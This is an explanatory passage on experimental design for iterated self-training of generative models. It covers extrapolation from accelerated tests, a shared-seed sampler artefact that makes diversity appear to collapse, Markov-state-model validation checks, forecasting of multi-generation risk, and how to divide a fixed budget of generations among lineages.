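Extrapolating from short lifetimes can work well, as it does for the learner that follows the majority of its examples. When one example in ten is misleading, a language lasts 36 generations on average with three examples per generation and 117 with five. If every further pair of examples multiplies the lifetime by the same factor, the language should last about 44,000 generations with fifteen. The true figure is about 30,000, so two short experiments give a fair estimate of a lifetime far too long to observe.

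Now suppose the lineage can also leave by a second route, with an average wait of 2,000 generations regardless of the number of examples. The lifetimes in the two accelerated tests hardly change, to 35 and 110 generations, and extrapolating from them gives 34,000 generations for fifteen examples. But the lineage with fifteen examples would last only about 1,900 generations, because it would usually leave by the second route. A third test with seven examples would give 310 generations instead of the 347 extrapolated from the other two. Establishing that difference would take hundreds of exits.

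Zhang and colleagues measured an error of this sort in their clothing images. They used generators trained without added noise to calculate a 9% risk that typical bags would fall below half their reference share by round six of a noisy loop. Typical bags fell below that level in 35% of the noisy chains.

### A fast clock in the sampler

Experimenters can also speed up a process by accident. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced a rapid loss of variety to the way vLLM, a program for running language models, handles random numbers. A seed fixes the sequence of random draws the program uses to pick tokens. When all the prompts in a batch share a seed, every answer gets the same draws at the same position. If the next generation reuses that seed, the draws repeat. These draws favour certain tokens, training makes those tokens more probable, and the same draws then favour them by a wider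 margin.

Liu and Han trained StableLM-2-1.6B on its own text in a restart design, with 2,100 texts per generation. When all texts used the same seed and it was reused every generation, the fraction of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. When the shared seed changed every generation, the fraction ended at 0.95. It stayed above 0.99 when each text had its own seed, even when those seeds were reused every generation. The fast loss therefore requires random draws that are the same across texts and repeat across generations. In all, seven models from five families lost variety with the reused shared seed and kept it with independent seeds.

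Their simplified model of the loop explains the speed. A token with probability p and draw x appears in a fraction of about exp(−x(1 − p)/p) of the texts, and training closes part of the gap between p and that fraction. If p is 2%, x is 0.05 and training closes half the gap, the token's probability rises to 5%, 23% and 54% over three generations. In this model, replaying the draw makes a probability of 1 an attractor for such a token, although nothing in the language model favours it. Lineages that start on opposite sides of a plateau could then converge because they share a seed.

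Shared draws also make comparisons between dataset sizes unreliable. Under the same model, 2,100 texts with shared draws sample a rare token about as noisily as two independent texts, so generating more texts would hardly reduce the noise.

Liu and Han gave each new text from the third-generation model its own seed to see how much of the change was in the weights. The share of distinct sequences recovered to 0.82, but the phrase that had filled every text still appeared in 46% of them. This test is worth running whenever a lineage changes quickly, because it separates what the model has learned from what the sampler adds.

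Liu and Han found this problem in a published study, *Collapse or Thrive?* by Kazdan and colleagues, which examines replacing and accumulating data. Its code used a shared, repeating seed. In the released data for one iteration of Gemma-2-27B, three quarters of the rows were texts that each occurred 54 to 60 times. Nobody has measured how much this affected the results. The theorem about accumulation doesn't depend on the sampler, but the Gemma experiments need to be repeated with independent seeds.

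Most of Liu and Han's conditions had only one lineage, and the effect was absent when the models sampled more conservatively. Not all fast change was an artefact, since three of their eight models became incoherent within three generations even with independent seeds.

### Measure over several intervals

Researchers who simulate molecules have a routine check for slow processes that their measurements only partly capture. They build a Markov state model, which sorts the molecule's shapes into states and counts how often it moves between them within a fixed interval, the lag τ. Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *LiveCoMS Roundtable*, a collection of specialists' views, call the relaxation times calculated from its eigenvalues *implied timescales*. As in the example with two basins, these should be the same at every lag if the states contain everything relevant. The *Chapman–Kolmogorov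 test* checks the whole matrix in a similar way:

T(nτ) = T(τ)ⁿ.

In words, taking n steps with the short-lag model should give the same probabilities as measuring directly over the long lag.

For a lineage, the correlation between scores a given number of generations apart can be used in place of the eigenvalue. For example, 70% of the variance in a score might come from a component that halves each generation, and 30% from one that shrinks by 1% each generation.

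| Lag in generations | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured correlation | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Correlation predicted from lag 1 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Implied timescale | 2.3 | 4.2 | 7.7 | 14 |

An experimenter who compared only successive generations would report a relaxation time of about two generations. The estimate rises with the lag, which reveals a slower process, but even at a lag of 20 generations it is far below that process's true relaxation time of 99.5 generations.

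In real simulations the timescales often rise and then level off as the lag increases. *Selecting Features for Markov Modeling* (2023), a study of a small protein, found that they levelled off at lags of about 10 nanoseconds. In the Chapman–Kolmogorov test that followed, the folded states matched the model's predictions perfectly, but the main unfolded states matched only roughly. Both checks are necessary because, as *Exploring the free energy gain of phase separation via Markov State Modeling* (2017) notes, steady timescales are not a strict test of the model.

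A lineage that has never left its basin can pass both checks, because the data contain no trace of the exit. Giangreco and Caflisch, two contributors to the roundtable, warn that when simulations are too short, the model's long-run state usually resembles whatever the researchers happened to sample. That state then doesn't show whether they sampled enough.

A noisy judge causes the opposite problem. It lowers the correlation by the same factor at every lag, which makes the implied timescale rise with lag even in a simple loop. Kaplan's null test, in which each model answers every question twice, would measure this noise so that we could correct for it. The rule must also stay the same during the measurement. *Exploring glassy dynamics with Markov state models from graph dynamical neural networks* (2021) handles glass that is still ageing by using only a period in which it ages very little.

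### Predict generations that don't exist yet

An experimenter can test a curve by fitting it to the early generations of a lineage and fixing it before training the later ones. An exponential decay, a power law and a decay to a floor can agree closely for a while, as they did for the owl preference that Vo and colleagues measured with a probe. But by generation 15, the power law and the floor of 0.56 would be 0.014 apart, seven times the largest error in the power law's three predictions. Five more generations could therefore have helped distinguish these two, but they would not have excluded every floor, because a lower one could fit the new points too.

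Zhang and colleagues tested how far prediction can go without fitting a curve. They trained many generators for a single generation on small datasets with different numbers of rare items, and measured what each produced. This gave them a matrix P of probabilities that a dataset with one count of rare items leads to a dataset with another. If μ holds the probabilities of the starting counts and h the chance of failure at each final count, the risk after six rounds is

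R = μ · P⁶ · h.

They fixed the forecasts before running the full chains. For nine of ten types of generator, trained on points in a plane, the predicted risk was off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the clothing images, it was off by 3.1 points across four settings. The method also took less computing than interpolating between full chains. In another set of image experiments, it used about 5,700 trained models and had an average error of 4.0 points, while interpolation used about 18,800 and had an average error of 6.4 points.

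The tenth generator, a standard version of the DDIM method, had an average error of 16.4 points because its response to its data changed over the rounds. Zhang and colleagues propose detecting such cases from the share of rare items that are still typical. Between rounds 3 and 5, this share fell by 18% in the tenth generator and by 2% to 7% in the others. They then applied the check to five new generators before validating them. They classified four as stable, but only two of those met all the conditions set in advance. The other two failed mostly because of a few borderline misses.

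The forecasts rely on more than the single generation that the paper's title suggests, because the datasets came from pilot chains that had already run to round 5, one round short of the end. Small errors also compound over longer horizons. If each generation keeps between 98.5% and 99.5% of a trait, between 91% and 97% of it remains after six generations, but between 22% and 61% after a hundred.

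### Spending two hundred generations

Suppose a laboratory can train 200 generations in total, and its judge has a random error of 5 points. It could run 20 lineages of 10 generations or 4 lineages of 50. The table uses the earlier examples of each mechanism.

| What is happening | 20 lineages of 10 | 4 lineages of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady drift in the score | Detectable from about 0.25 points per generation | Detectable from about 0.05 points per generation |
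| Weak pull on a trait copied through 1,000 answers | Probably missed | Probably missed |
| Escape over a barrier, 0.5% risk per generation | 63% chance of at least one exit | 63% chance of at least one exit |
| Saddle with 5% growth | No exits | About an even chance of at least one exit |
| Ghost, starting from its centre | Moves one point, so missed | All four lineages leave |
| A second basin that one lineage in ten enters at once | 88% chance of seeing it | 34% chance of seeing it |

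The long lineages are better for anything that builds up over time, while the short ones are better for differences between copies.

A staged design can combine many short runs with a few long ones. The laboratory starts four lineages at 45 and four at 75 and trains each for ten generations, which uses 80 generations in total. Every text gets its own seed, and every model answers the test twice. If the two groups move toward each other and meet, the loop has a restoring force. The laboratory then picks three lineages at random, so that nobody can choose the most interesting ones, and trains them for another forty generations.

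If the meeting point is an attractor, it should not drift. With three lineages, we can detect a drift of about 0.08 points per generation, or roughly 3 points over the forty generations. If the groups don't move towards each other in the first ten generations, it is better to use the remaining 120 generations to test smaller displacements, and then lineages with half the data.

If the risk of escape is 0.1% per generation, there is an 82% chance of seeing no escape in the 200 generations, however the laboratory divides them among runs. Detecting such a risk within this budget would require running a faster version of the loop and extrapolating back to the original.
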